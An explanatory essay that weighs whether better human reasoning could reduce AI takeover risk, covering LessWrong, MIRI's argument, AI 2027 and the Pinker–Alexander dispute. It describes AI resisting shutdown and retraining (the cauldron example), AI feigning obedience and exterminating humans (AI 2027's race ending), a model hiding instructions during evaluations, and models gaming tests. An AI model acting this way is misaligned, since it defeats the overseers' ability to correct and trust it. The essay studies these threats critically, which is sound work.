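# Can Better Human Reasoning Reduce the Risks of Advanced AI?

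## The claim and what it depends on

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control also believe that better human thinking would make this less likely. This belief is associated with the rationalist community, which grew up in the late 2000s around the website LessWrong and related blogs. The name has little to do with philosophical rationalism, the view that reason is a source of knowledge independent of experience. Members study how human judgement goes wrong and try to correct these faults in themselves, and many put much of their effort into the danger from AI.

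Interest in better reasoning and concern about AI were linked early on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, between 2006 and 2009. In *AI #1*, the first of his blog's weekly surveys of AI, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) explains that Yudkowsky wrote them because seeing why AI was dangerous required thinking well, which few people were able and willing to do. By Mowshowitz's account, the movement's original plan was in large part to teach people to think well first, so that they might then understand the danger and do something useful about it. He still believes a version of this.

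The plan combines three questions that a person can answer separately: whether AI takeover is a real risk, whether anything can make people reason better, and whether better reasoning would change what happens. For example, a statistics teacher may be sure that her lessons improve her students' reasoning even if she thinks takeover is a fantasy. A safety researcher who thinks takeover is likely may expect no benefit from such lessons.

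### The terms

Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. For example, you look round a room, conclude that there is a bookcase against the wall, and find one there when you go over for a book. Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve your goals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes as adopting suitable means to your ends. For example, someone who has to be at work by nine takes the train that arrives at ten to nine.

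Better reasoning doesn't always lead to better outcomes. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, a 2011 chapter that leads into a discussion of machine superintelligence, mentions people who would get more of what they want by studying rationality less and working on their social skills. With AI, the consequences are worse. An engineer may have accurate beliefs about a system's hazards and build it anyway because she wants her company to be first. Given what she wants, her choice may not be a reasoning error.

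A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, such as favouring evidence for what one already believes. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* defines a bias more strictly as a particular way of violating logic, probability theory or decision theory. In Yudkowsky's standard example, people hear a description of a man named Bill and rate "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". This violates probability theory. If ten of a hundred men like Bill play jazz, at most ten can be accountants who play jazz. The probability of one thing is never lower than the probability of that thing together with another, or P(A) ≥ P(A, B).

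Psychologists like such problems because they can mark an answer wrong without knowing anything about Bill. Most decisions about AI can't be checked this way. Nobody has a formula for the chance that a new training method will produce a system that deceives its makers, and a person's estimates can follow every rule of probability and still be far from the truth. So a lower score for bias on a psychologist's test is some evidence of better judgement about AI, but probably not very strong evidence.

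Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A program that outdid the best chemists, lawyers and generals at their own jobs, as well as every grandmaster at chess, would qualify, but one that could only play chess would not.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. For example, a company that wants an assistant to tell customers the truth might train it on customers' ratings and end up with one that flatters them. ASIS's *2026 international safety report*, an article on a large review of AI risks, quotes a definition that also includes conflict with society's intentions.

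AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. For example, AI systems might run the power grids, factories and weapons in their own way, with no government able to switch them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would want control needs a separate argument, and critics dispute the premises of the one that rationalists give.

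### Four routes from better reasoning to lower risk

If takeover is a real risk, better reasoning might reduce it in four fairly different ways, which depend on different people reasoning better.

One route is through the public. If more voters, officials and investors judged the danger correctly, they would support precautions that fit its size. Mowshowitz describes this route when he writes about raising the general level of sanity. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* offers an example, as its author names an understanding of rationality as the main reason for taking the problems of superintelligence seriously. But if the danger is smaller than rationalists believe, better judgement would make the public less worried. One person's account of coming to take the danger seriously cannot settle whether that person now judges it more accurately.

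Safety researchers are a much smaller group, and the hope is that better reasoning would help them make fewer errors. A researcher who has spent two years on a method for controlling AI systems has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous test result as a pass. Anna Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, argued that the field lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked people who endorse AI safety. Salamon was a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and she wanted it to concentrate on the relatively small groups of people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, summarises a similar project of Salamon's. According to the summary, even people with very high IQs have biases that are especially likely to affect their judgement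 of AI alignment, and leaders in the field had found practice in overcoming bias crucial to progress. These claims were made to support a grant of $111,757, so they show what the applicants believed and are not measured results.

Better reasoning might also help the leaders of companies and states make better decisions and cooperate more. Mowshowitz thinks that a much greater ability to cooperate, including between countries, would help a good deal, but it is less clear how far better reasoning would provide that ability. Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* describes agreements that every decision-maker would gladly accept if they could trust the others to keep to them. Two governments in that position may both be reasoning flawlessly but lack a way to check on each other. Forethought proposes that AI systems could help to provide one, for instance as arms inspectors that would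 not leak secrets. Clear thinking might lead the governments to ask for such inspectors, but it would not remove the need for them.

Lastly, better reasoning might help the people who use and supervise AI systems to catch more of the systems' errors and resist manipulation. An obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage this bias and weaken critical thinking. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* describes one study from the report, in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. Missing a tumour is very different from failing to prevent an AI takeover, and the clinicians may have lost visual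 skill more than a habit of reasoning. The study is still relevant because supervisors who rely on AI may be getting worse at their job while it gets harder. The report also finds that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so even a supervisor who reasons well about test results could misjudge a system that behaves differently under test.

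### Three tests, and a sum

Any proposal to lower the risk along one of these routes has three tests to pass.

1. Does the intervention improve reasoning?
2. Does the gain last, and does it transfer?
3. Does it reach decisions that affect the risk?

Improvement has to mean better answers, measured against people who did not get the training or the tool. Knowing the names of the biases is not enough. CFAR's *Mission* acknowledges that biases continue to influence people who know they have them. Feeling that one thinks more clearly is not enough either, since people can feel clear-headed and still be wrong.

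Transfer means applying a trained skill to problems unlike those used to teach it. Suppose a student learns from the case of Bill that adding a detail can never make a story more probable. A month later she reads a vivid account of an AI system that escapes from a laboratory, copies itself to servers abroad and bribes an engineer to protect it. If she notices that the whole sequence is less likely than the escape alone, the lesson has lasted and transferred. If she only does well on further questions about accountants, the lesson has not transferred, or not far enough to matter here.

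Even a perfect reasoning course won't reduce the risk from AI if the people who take it never make decisions about AI, though it may help them in other ways.

A sum with invented figures shows how the tests combine. Suppose half of the risk of takeover comes through errors of judgement. The other half would remain even if everybody reasoned perfectly, say because nobody can solve the technical problems in time. Suppose training reaches a fifth of the people who decide, and removes three in ten of their errors. Then the share of the risk that the training removes is

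0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

A 10% chance of takeover would fall to 9.7%. The reduction is small even though none of the three figures multiplied to get it looks too low by itself. Removing three in ten of anybody's errors, for example, would be a good result for a course.

The 0.3 must measure the gain in real decisions about AI, some time after the course has ended. If two thirds of that gain fades or fails to transfer, 0.3 becomes 0.1 and the programme removes 1% of the risk. The 0.5 describes where the danger comes from, and training people does not change it.

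The remaining figure is the middle one, the fifth of people whom training reaches. Using it assumes that all errors matter equally, so that reaching a fifth of the people means reaching a fifth of the harm that errors do. This is surely false of AI, where a handful of people decide what the largest companies build and what governments allow. Suppose training reaches only ten of a thousand decision-makers. If all their errors matter equally, the middle figure is 0.01 and the training removes 0.15% of the risk. But if those ten make the decisions that carry 60% of the risk from error, the middle figure is 0.6 and the training removes 9%, sixty times as much, with the same effect on each person who takes it.

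So if training reaches only a few key people, its effect on the risk depends mostly on how much of the dangerous decision-making they control. This is the reasoning behind Salamon's small sets of people. The project that Kumar describes planned a workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, so its effect would depend on how much those 45 later decided. A disappointing average result in a trial therefore does not refute the claim, because the average student's errors may hardly affect the risk. Likewise, training that works impressively for volunteers may not lower the risk at all if the people who run the laboratories never enrol.

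### How the claim can fail from both sides

The claim holds only if the risk is large enough to be worth reducing, yet small or tractable enough for better reasoning to reduce it. Critics dispute both conditions.

The claim is weaker if the risk from AI is overstated. ASIS notes that experts' opinions on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary greatly, with some calling it implausible. If training removes 3% of the risk of takeover, it lowers a one-in-ten chance by three in a thousand, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance by only three in a million. In the second case, money spent on training for this reason could probably be better spent elsewhere. Mowshowitz answers that helping people to think is useful even if powerful AI is far away or never arrives. That seems right, but it is a reason to teach people to think, and doesn't support the claim that doing so reduces the risks of AI.

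The risk may also be too large for better reasoning to be enough. Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) says human extinction may be more likely than not. Its main recommendation is an international ban on developing more powerful AI. It says other measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

This could be true if one surviving error is enough for disaster. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 50% chance of making a fatal mistake. The chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If training reaches everybody at all ten companies and removes 30% of their errors, each company's chance falls to 35%, but the chance of disaster falls only to 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or 98.7%. With all of the risk due to error and everybody reached, the simpler calculation would have given a 30% reduction.

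A supporter of the claim can reply that a ban is itself a decision, and that leaders who reasoned better would be more likely to agree on one. The hope then rests on heads of government rather than the companies' engineers, and their reasoning would have to improve before AI becomes dangerous. If only a few years separate useful AI from dangerous AI, a generation of clearer thinkers may not have time to grow up and take office.

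Better thinking could also make things worse. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) discusses this worry about human intelligence amplification, the use of biological or technical means to raise people's cognitive ability. Several people had asked its author, who works on the subject, whether having more very clever people would mean more people building artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind) that is misaligned by default. The question also applies to training, because instrumental rationality serves whatever goal a person already has. Although Mowshowitz believes in clear thinking, he finds it highly plausible that efforts to solve the problem of dangerous AI have on balance made it much worse by drawing interest to AI. If a course makes a laboratory's engineers better at testing the next system and also faster at building it, the risk may rise or fall depending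 on which gain is larger, but a product of three positive numbers can only show it falling.

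## LessWrong's argument that AI could take over

Yudkowsky was writing about AI and bias before LessWrong existed. In *Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several mailing lists, he asked readers to look for gross mistakes in two chapters he had drafted for a book on global catastrophes, one on AI as a threat to humanity's existence and one on errors of judgement. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began a blog called Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong as a separate site for a wider group of writers.

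Much of the Sequences is about belief in general. Yudkowsky encourages readers to hold beliefs as probabilities and to adjust them with Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far new evidence should move a belief. One form of it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of one to nine) that a certain AI system would deceive its makers. She then sees a test result that is three times as likely from a deceptive system as from an honest one. Her odds rise to three to nine, or 25%. A reader who started at 90% (nine to one) would move to twenty-seven to one, or 96%. Both have used the evidence correctly, so people who share this method can still disagree greatly about AI, as rationalists do.

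Many readers probably came to LessWrong for its writing on reasoning and encountered its argument about AI later. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 readers, a quarter had discovered the site through Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter.

### How biases could hide an extinction risk

In his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Yudkowsky reasons that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, so anyone who does destroy it will probably do so by mistake. He then describes mistakes people made in psychology experiments and suggests how similar mistakes might affect judgements about extinction.

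People often judge how common something is by its availability, meaning how easily examples come to mind. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people judged that accidents cause as many deaths as disease, although disease causes about sixteen times as many. He also mentions people on flood plains who refuse flood insurance even when a subsidy makes it very cheap. One explanation is that they don't worry about floods worse than the worst one they remember. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people who judge by memory will tend to underestimate the chance of one.

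Scope neglect is a failure to care more when a problem is bigger. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People probably pictured one exhausted bird and based their answer on that. In another study, people offered only four times as much to remove a risk of death from drinking water that was 600 times larger. If concern grows this slowly, a threat to eight billion people will get little more attention than a threat to a city. Yudkowsky thinks extinction may even switch people into a different way of thinking. He describes, in a passage reproduced on Pablo Stafforini's site, people who would never hurt a child but who wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive when they hear of a risk to everyone.

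The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by one overall feeling about it. In an experiment on technologies such as nuclear power, people who learned that the benefits were larger also thought the risks were smaller, though they had learned nothing about the risks. Someone who is excited about AI's promise for medicine may therefore feel that it is safe. Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. He once expected more good from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. After working through the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits but worried about AI much more.

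These experiments were about birds, water and power stations, and Yudkowsky inferred that their findings apply to extinction. Availability can also make people overestimate a risk. He complains that journalists writing about AI treat the *Terminator* films almost as documentaries, and anyone who has seen those films can easily recall a vivid example of a machine takeover. Showing that people have a bad reason for feeling safe also doesn't show that they are in danger. A man who thinks his house won't flood because it never has is reasoning badly, but he may still be right if the house is on a hill.

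Yudkowsky warns that knowing about bias can make people better at dismissing arguments they dislike, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce risk by teaching people about bias. He cites a study of students reading arguments about gun control and affirmative action, in which those who knew most about politics were more prone to reject arguments they disliked because they had more counterarguments to draw on. Similarly, a rationalist who has read about availability and scope neglect can use them to explain why other people aren't worried about AI, and may spend less time on their reasons. Yudkowsky advises people to look just as hard for errors in their own ideas, though this is difficult to do.

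### From smarter machines to wrong goals

So the claim that AI is dangerous needs an argument about AI itself. A recent version is MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which the institute posted on its own site in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. It has five parts:

1. AI will not stop at human ability.
2. Superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. Its goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
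4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill us.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this.

MIRI argues that human ability is not a ceiling for AI, and cites the board game Go as evidence. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten a human professional to never losing to the strongest. Computers also have physical advantages over brains. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power much more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull. An AI that is good at AI research could also speed up work on its successors, which might then speed it up further.

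Go is a convenient example, because a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time. Nobody can run a million wars or drug trials. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time. It expects very fast thinkers to find ways around much of this delay, just as space probe designers run cheap simulations because they can't afford many launches. The psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, doubts that intelligence brings this kind of power.

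MIRI uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean persistently changing the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome. This doesn't require feelings or desires. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, has neither, but if you block its attack on one side of the board, it finds another way to win. MIRI thinks any long and difficult task requires nearly the same behaviour. An AI managing the construction of a railway, for example, is no use if it gives up when a supplier goes bankrupt or a tunnel floods. Companies will pay for systems that don't give up, and are already trying to build them. This seems like a good argument that useful AI will be persistent, but a weaker argument that its persistence will extend beyond the task it was given.

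The argument next uses the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, making a chess program stronger doesn't make it kinder. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) applies the thesis to superintelligence, arguing that because machines do not share our evolutionary history, they wouldn't automatically acquire a lust for power or a sense of fairness and compassion.

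The orthogonality thesis rules out the idea that a sufficiently clever AI is bound to be good, but leaves open what kind of AI a company will build. MIRI expects AIs to have the wrong goals because of how they are trained. Engineers run a process that adjusts a modern AI system's internal connections until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and they can't tell from the result what it will pursue in new circumstances. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave us a taste for sugar and fat that served us well until we invented junk food. Similarly, training an AI to earn high ratings may give it some other goal that only coincides with high ratings during training.

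This creates two separate problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a powerful AI to pursue, and inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. If a company trains an assistant to maximise sales and it cheats customers, the company chose a bad goal. If the company trains it to be honest and it learns to be honest only about things the company checks, the goal was fine but the training didn't instil it. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and thinks researchers are nowhere near solving it.

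Testing may not help much, because an AI that would seize power if it could, and that understands its situation, has reason to behave well while it can't. MIRI compares testing such an AI to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game, while he knows you are watching, to find out whether he would abuse real power. It cites an experiment from January 2024 in which researchers at Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret during evaluations. The experiment is evidence that a model can hide a goal people deliberately gave it, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. The comparison with evolution is loose too, because nobody inspected evolution's results or tried again with better data. MIRI answers that trying again works only while failures are survivable, and that with superintelligence researchers must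 succeed at the first attempt that matters.

### From a harmless goal to a lethal one

In a talk at Google that he published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the example of filling a cauldron. A version with invented numbers shows how even such a harmless goal can go wrong.

Suppose an AI gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is full at noon and 0 if it isn't, and always picks the plan with the highest expected score. It could simply fetch water. There is a 4% chance that somebody switches it off before it finishes, and if it does finish, a 1% chance that the cauldron leaks or somebody empties it before noon. The expected score of this plan is

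0.96 × 0.99 = 0.950.

If the AI disables its off switch first, the 4% disappears and the expected score is 0.99. If it also locks the door and keeps a spare barrel of water ready, the expected score might rise to 0.999. The cauldron is never full enough for the AI to stop taking precautions. The score depends only on the cauldron, so locking out the staff and wetting the floor don't count against any plan.

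Changing the goal later would also be difficult. Suppose the staff want to retrain the AI to sweep the floor. An AI that sweeps floors may leave the cauldron empty, which would score badly under the current goal. So the AI has the same reason to prevent the retraining as it had to disable the switch.

Much the same argument applies to other goals. If an AI's goal were to prove a theorem or, as in Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, to find a great television at a great price, being switched off would still get in the way, and money and computing power would still be useful. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. It explains how an AI with no survival instinct could still act to preserve itself.

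MIRI argues that more careful designers wouldn't have made the cauldron AI safe. They could take off points for each person locked out and each litre on the floor, but they can't foresee every strategy that a much better planner might find, so some harmful plan will remain that loses no points. MIRI adds that nobody has a reliable way to install even a well-chosen goal. The strength of this argument depends on whether real AI systems will push a goal as far as the cauldron AI does, since an assistant that had learned to do a decent job and then stop would leave the switch alone.

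*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* notes that a wide variety of goals must favour strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity, and not merely favour some of the same means. MIRI offers three reasons to think they do. We depend on air, water, sunlight and food, all of which an AI could put to other uses. We might build a second superintelligence with different goals, which makes us a threat. And even an AI that had no reason to fear us could kill us as a side effect, for instance if its factories multiplied until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

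Some critics think an AI would do better to trade with us. A country that is better at making everything can still gain from trade with a weaker one, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. MIRI replies that this argument holds only while trading is worth more to the stronger side than taking over. People stopped employing most horses once they had cars, and many of the horses were slaughtered. On this view, even if humans could do something useful for a superintelligence, our survival would depend on whether keeping us alive to do it was the best use of the land and energy we need.

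MIRI imagines that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than we do. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects them to beat us for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one. They would have no reason to warn us, and could prepare several attacks, only one of which would have to work.

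MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene soon, which requires a lot of confidence in every step of the argument. If each of the first four claims has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach 90% overall, they need to average more than 97% each. In his chapter on bias, Yudkowsky warns that people overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. He also warns that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, and MIRI thinks extinction is like this because a superintelligence could kill us in so many ways. Having many ways to die makes the fourth claim more probable, but it adds little support for the claim that the AI will have the wrong goals.

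### The race ending of *AI 2027*

MIRI says that predicting the details of a takeover seems impossible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tried anyway with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Their scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month and has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

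In the race ending, OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. By 2027 its latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned but acts obedient. The company doesn't slow down because it fears losing the race. Agent-4's successors take over more and more of the company's work and then the government's. An apparent peace deal between the American and Chinese systems leads to a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves neither population. Robot factories spread. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans have become an obstacle, the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone.

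Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes this last part in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that the scenario gives the attacker technology far beyond today's, and that the people defending themselves would have such technology too. Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending, humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although OpenBrain thinks it has. If that is right, people would have advanced defences but couldn't trust the systems running them. So Buterin's objection is strongest if alignment is at least partly solvable, and the disagreement about biology is largely a disagreement about MIRI's third claim.

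The rule from the case of Bill implies that a story this detailed is very unlikely to come true as written. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he describes a trade-off between being likely to be right and being specific enough to be useful. The detail is useful because other people can check it.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, it had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the best model got 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending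 on what they counted and how they combined it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, mid-2027 would bring AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They call the section on mid-2026 more of a miss, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted.

These are fairly good results for such specific predictions, but the authors graded their own predictions. They also dropped some older ones in August, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may account for part of the improvement since February. A larger limitation is that the measurable predictions are mostly about capability, money and computing power, and AI could advance at exactly the predicted speed and still be controllable. Events up to August 2026 could not settle whether systems like Agent-4's successors would kill everyone, because the scenario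 puts that in 2030.

### How far rationalists disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares are at the pessimistic end. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everybody on Earth will die. MIRI's *The Problem*, written independently of the book, reaches the same conclusion. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, which it thinks could take several generations. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", meaning that governments would track specialised AI hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who reject a ban might still want the switch in case of smaller accidents.

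Alexander's estimates of the chance of catastrophe have ranged from about one in five to one in three. These are far below MIRI's figure, but someone who believes even the lowest estimate has reason to support precautions that require large sacrifices, and may want many of the same ones as Yudkowsky. Others in the community expect much less to happen soon. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a LessWrong post, calls the scenario's predictions "way off" and forecasts that AI will not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

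According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues now want to delay superintelligence until 2040. Their plan of July 2026 would do this by slowing research, making the laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. They don't think people can prevent superintelligence permanently. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal and not a prediction, and discusses how the United States and China might agree to slow down.

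Some members take the danger seriously but think that working for a pause is a mistake. Part of the disagreement is about how much warning there will be. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a commenter estimates that takeover would be about three times less likely if researchers had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became superintelligent. The discussion then turns to whether it is better to improve the odds during those three years or to push for a pause. If safety researchers would learn most from the nearly human-level systems, a pause that came too early could use up political goodwill while they learned little.

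A pause could also stop only the most careful companies and let the others catch up. MIRI accepts this point about voluntary pauses and therefore argues for a ban that covers every country. An opponent can instead conclude that some developers will get around any pause. Neither is necessarily making an error that a course on cognitive bias would correct. They disagree about how governments would behave, which is more a question of politics and enforcement than of AI.

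Some rationalists, like Mowshowitz, still expect better reasoning to help. *AI 2027* works through a concrete future and is meant to lead people to notice questions they had missed. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Getting Vance to read the scenario is far from changing his decisions, but it does bring the argument to someone whose decisions matter.

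MIRI's first priority is now an international halt to advanced AI development. It still thinks bad reasoning is part of the problem, and lists errors that lead people to underestimate the danger, including availability bias and a poor sense of how fast exponential growth is. But it doesn't expect better reasoning among researchers to be enough. It thinks even a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment would probably fail, because whoever ran it would have to pick out the few sound proposals from people with strong incentives to exaggerate, both to themselves and to others. MIRI also thinks clear evidence of danger might not move governments, since by then their economies may depend too heavily on AI for them to shut it down.

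## The Pinker–Alexander dispute over machine intelligence and goals

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written several books defending reason and progress, has doubted the argument for AI takeover since at least 2018, when he criticised it in *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate on 20 September 2026. Shapira says in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* that the stakes are $5,000 against $1,000.

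Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thinks debates with an audience vote turn a complex issue into a choice between two sides and reward clever put-downs. But he stood by his view that most takeover scenarios are preposterous, and gave his reasons. Alexander replied on his blog. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, and admitted he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November.

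Pinker writes that he and Alexander are both rationalists and agree on almost everything. He means that they both value reason, but he is critical of the LessWrong community. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him accusing people who fear AI of sharing a bad habit with parts of that community. He says they start from a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains of reasoning do fail easily, as the calculation with MIRI's four claims showed, but some hold, and the only way to find out is to check the individual steps.

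### Whether intelligence is one thing

Pinker first argues, in a passage Alexander quotes, that takeover scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. A squirrel may remember where it buried its nuts better than a professor remembers where she left her keys. Pinker adds that any such system can know only what somebody has found out by observation and experiment.

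Alexander answers that he only needs the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass us. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity. A snake is longer than a man but not as tall, so it's hard to say which is bigger, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a man.

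He also offers evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor g. Alexander says researchers have found something similar in rats and in comparisons between species. The AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. According to Alexander, a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI).

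Variance measures how widely scores are spread, using squared distances from the average. If one factor explains 80% of the variance, 20% remains, and the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45. Predictions based on that factor alone would therefore typically miss by about 45% as much as guessing the average every time. Such a factor is strong, but a model could still be much better or worse at a particular task than the factor predicts.

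Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, suggested to Pinker by email that arguments about g may have led people to imagine a single scale running across species. That would explain where the idea came from, but not the AI scores. Alexander explains the scores by saying that larger models with more training data get better at nearly everything, much as animals with more neurons do. This seems right for the models so far, but it doesn't show how well a future model would do at winning a war or deceiving a government, since the tests cover neither.

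Alexander has the better record of predictions in this dispute. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email discussion in which Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 failed when asked how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander correctly predicted that larger models would overcome such failures.

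Nobody knows where AI improvement will stop. Alexander expects it to level off eventually, but says there is no compelling argument that it will do so just below human ability. That is fair, but he has no proof that it will continue far above human ability either. Pinker is right that experiments take time, and even MIRI accepts this. An AI could take over without knowing everything, as long as it knew enough. Neither writer can settle by argument how much of that knowledge it could work out without waiting for experiments, because that is an empirical question.

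### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker thinks AI takeover scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. He had made the same objection in *Enlightenment Now*. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and the end has to come from somewhere else, so even a machine much cleverer than us would need some reason to take control. Humans evolved to be both clever and competitive because our ancestors fought over food, mates and status and the winners left more children, but a chess program has no such history.

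Pinker's view is partly consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that being intelligent doesn't commit a machine to any particular goal. This is why his line about machines developing "an alpha-male lust for domination" frustrated commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. They thought he had overlooked instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek power as a means to some other goal. Clark explains in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that this requires only "competence aimed at a goal", not a wish to dominate. A hospital director, for example, can spend her whole career raising money without being greedy.

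Pinker's objection works against films in which robots rebel out of resentment, but not against MIRI's argument, in which the AI resents nobody. Some critics think MIRI gives up too much by leaving desire out of its argument. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess engine Stockfish wants to win as a matter of definition, when the answer affects what an AI will do.

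It makes no difference on the chessboard, because Stockfish finds the winning move either way, but the critic has a point about what happens away from the board. Stockfish does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer, although that would help it avoid losing, because it searches only through chess moves. An AI can pursue a goal relentlessly within a task and still ignore everything outside it. But companies now want AI agents that can use a computer freely, and those agents may well be able to act to prevent someone from unplugging them.

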